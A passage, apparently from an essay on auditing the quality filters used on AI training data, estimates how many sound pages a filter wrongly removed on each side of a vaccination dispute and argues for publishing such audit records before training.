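kept: 110 × 2,220 = 244,200

share removed = 25,200 / (25,200 + 244,200) = 9.4%

These are samples, so the true share is probably between about 7% and 12%. For supporters of compulsory vaccination, the corresponding counts were 8 and 430, which gives 0.4%.

An outsider could use this record to show that the developer made a poor decision. The filter correctly removed 144,000 pages and wrongly removed 36,000. By the developer's own weights, one wrongful removal does as much harm as four correct removals do good, so the filter had no net benefit. It also removed a much larger share of sound pages from one side than from the other. The dissenting reader was right to want it suspended. Nobody could have learned this from a list of sources or a statement that the developer had filtered its data for quality.

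The audit wouldn't cost much. If four readers each spend three minutes on each of the 1,400 pages, the work takes 280 hours, or $28,000 at $100 an hour. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it had spent about $4 million on data processing for one fairly small model. A developer couldn't afford such an audit for every topic, but it could afford a few dozen, starting with the disputes on which its filters remove the most text.

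An appeal can't change a finished model, so the developer should publish the record after collecting the corpus but before training on it, while it can still restore the missing pages.
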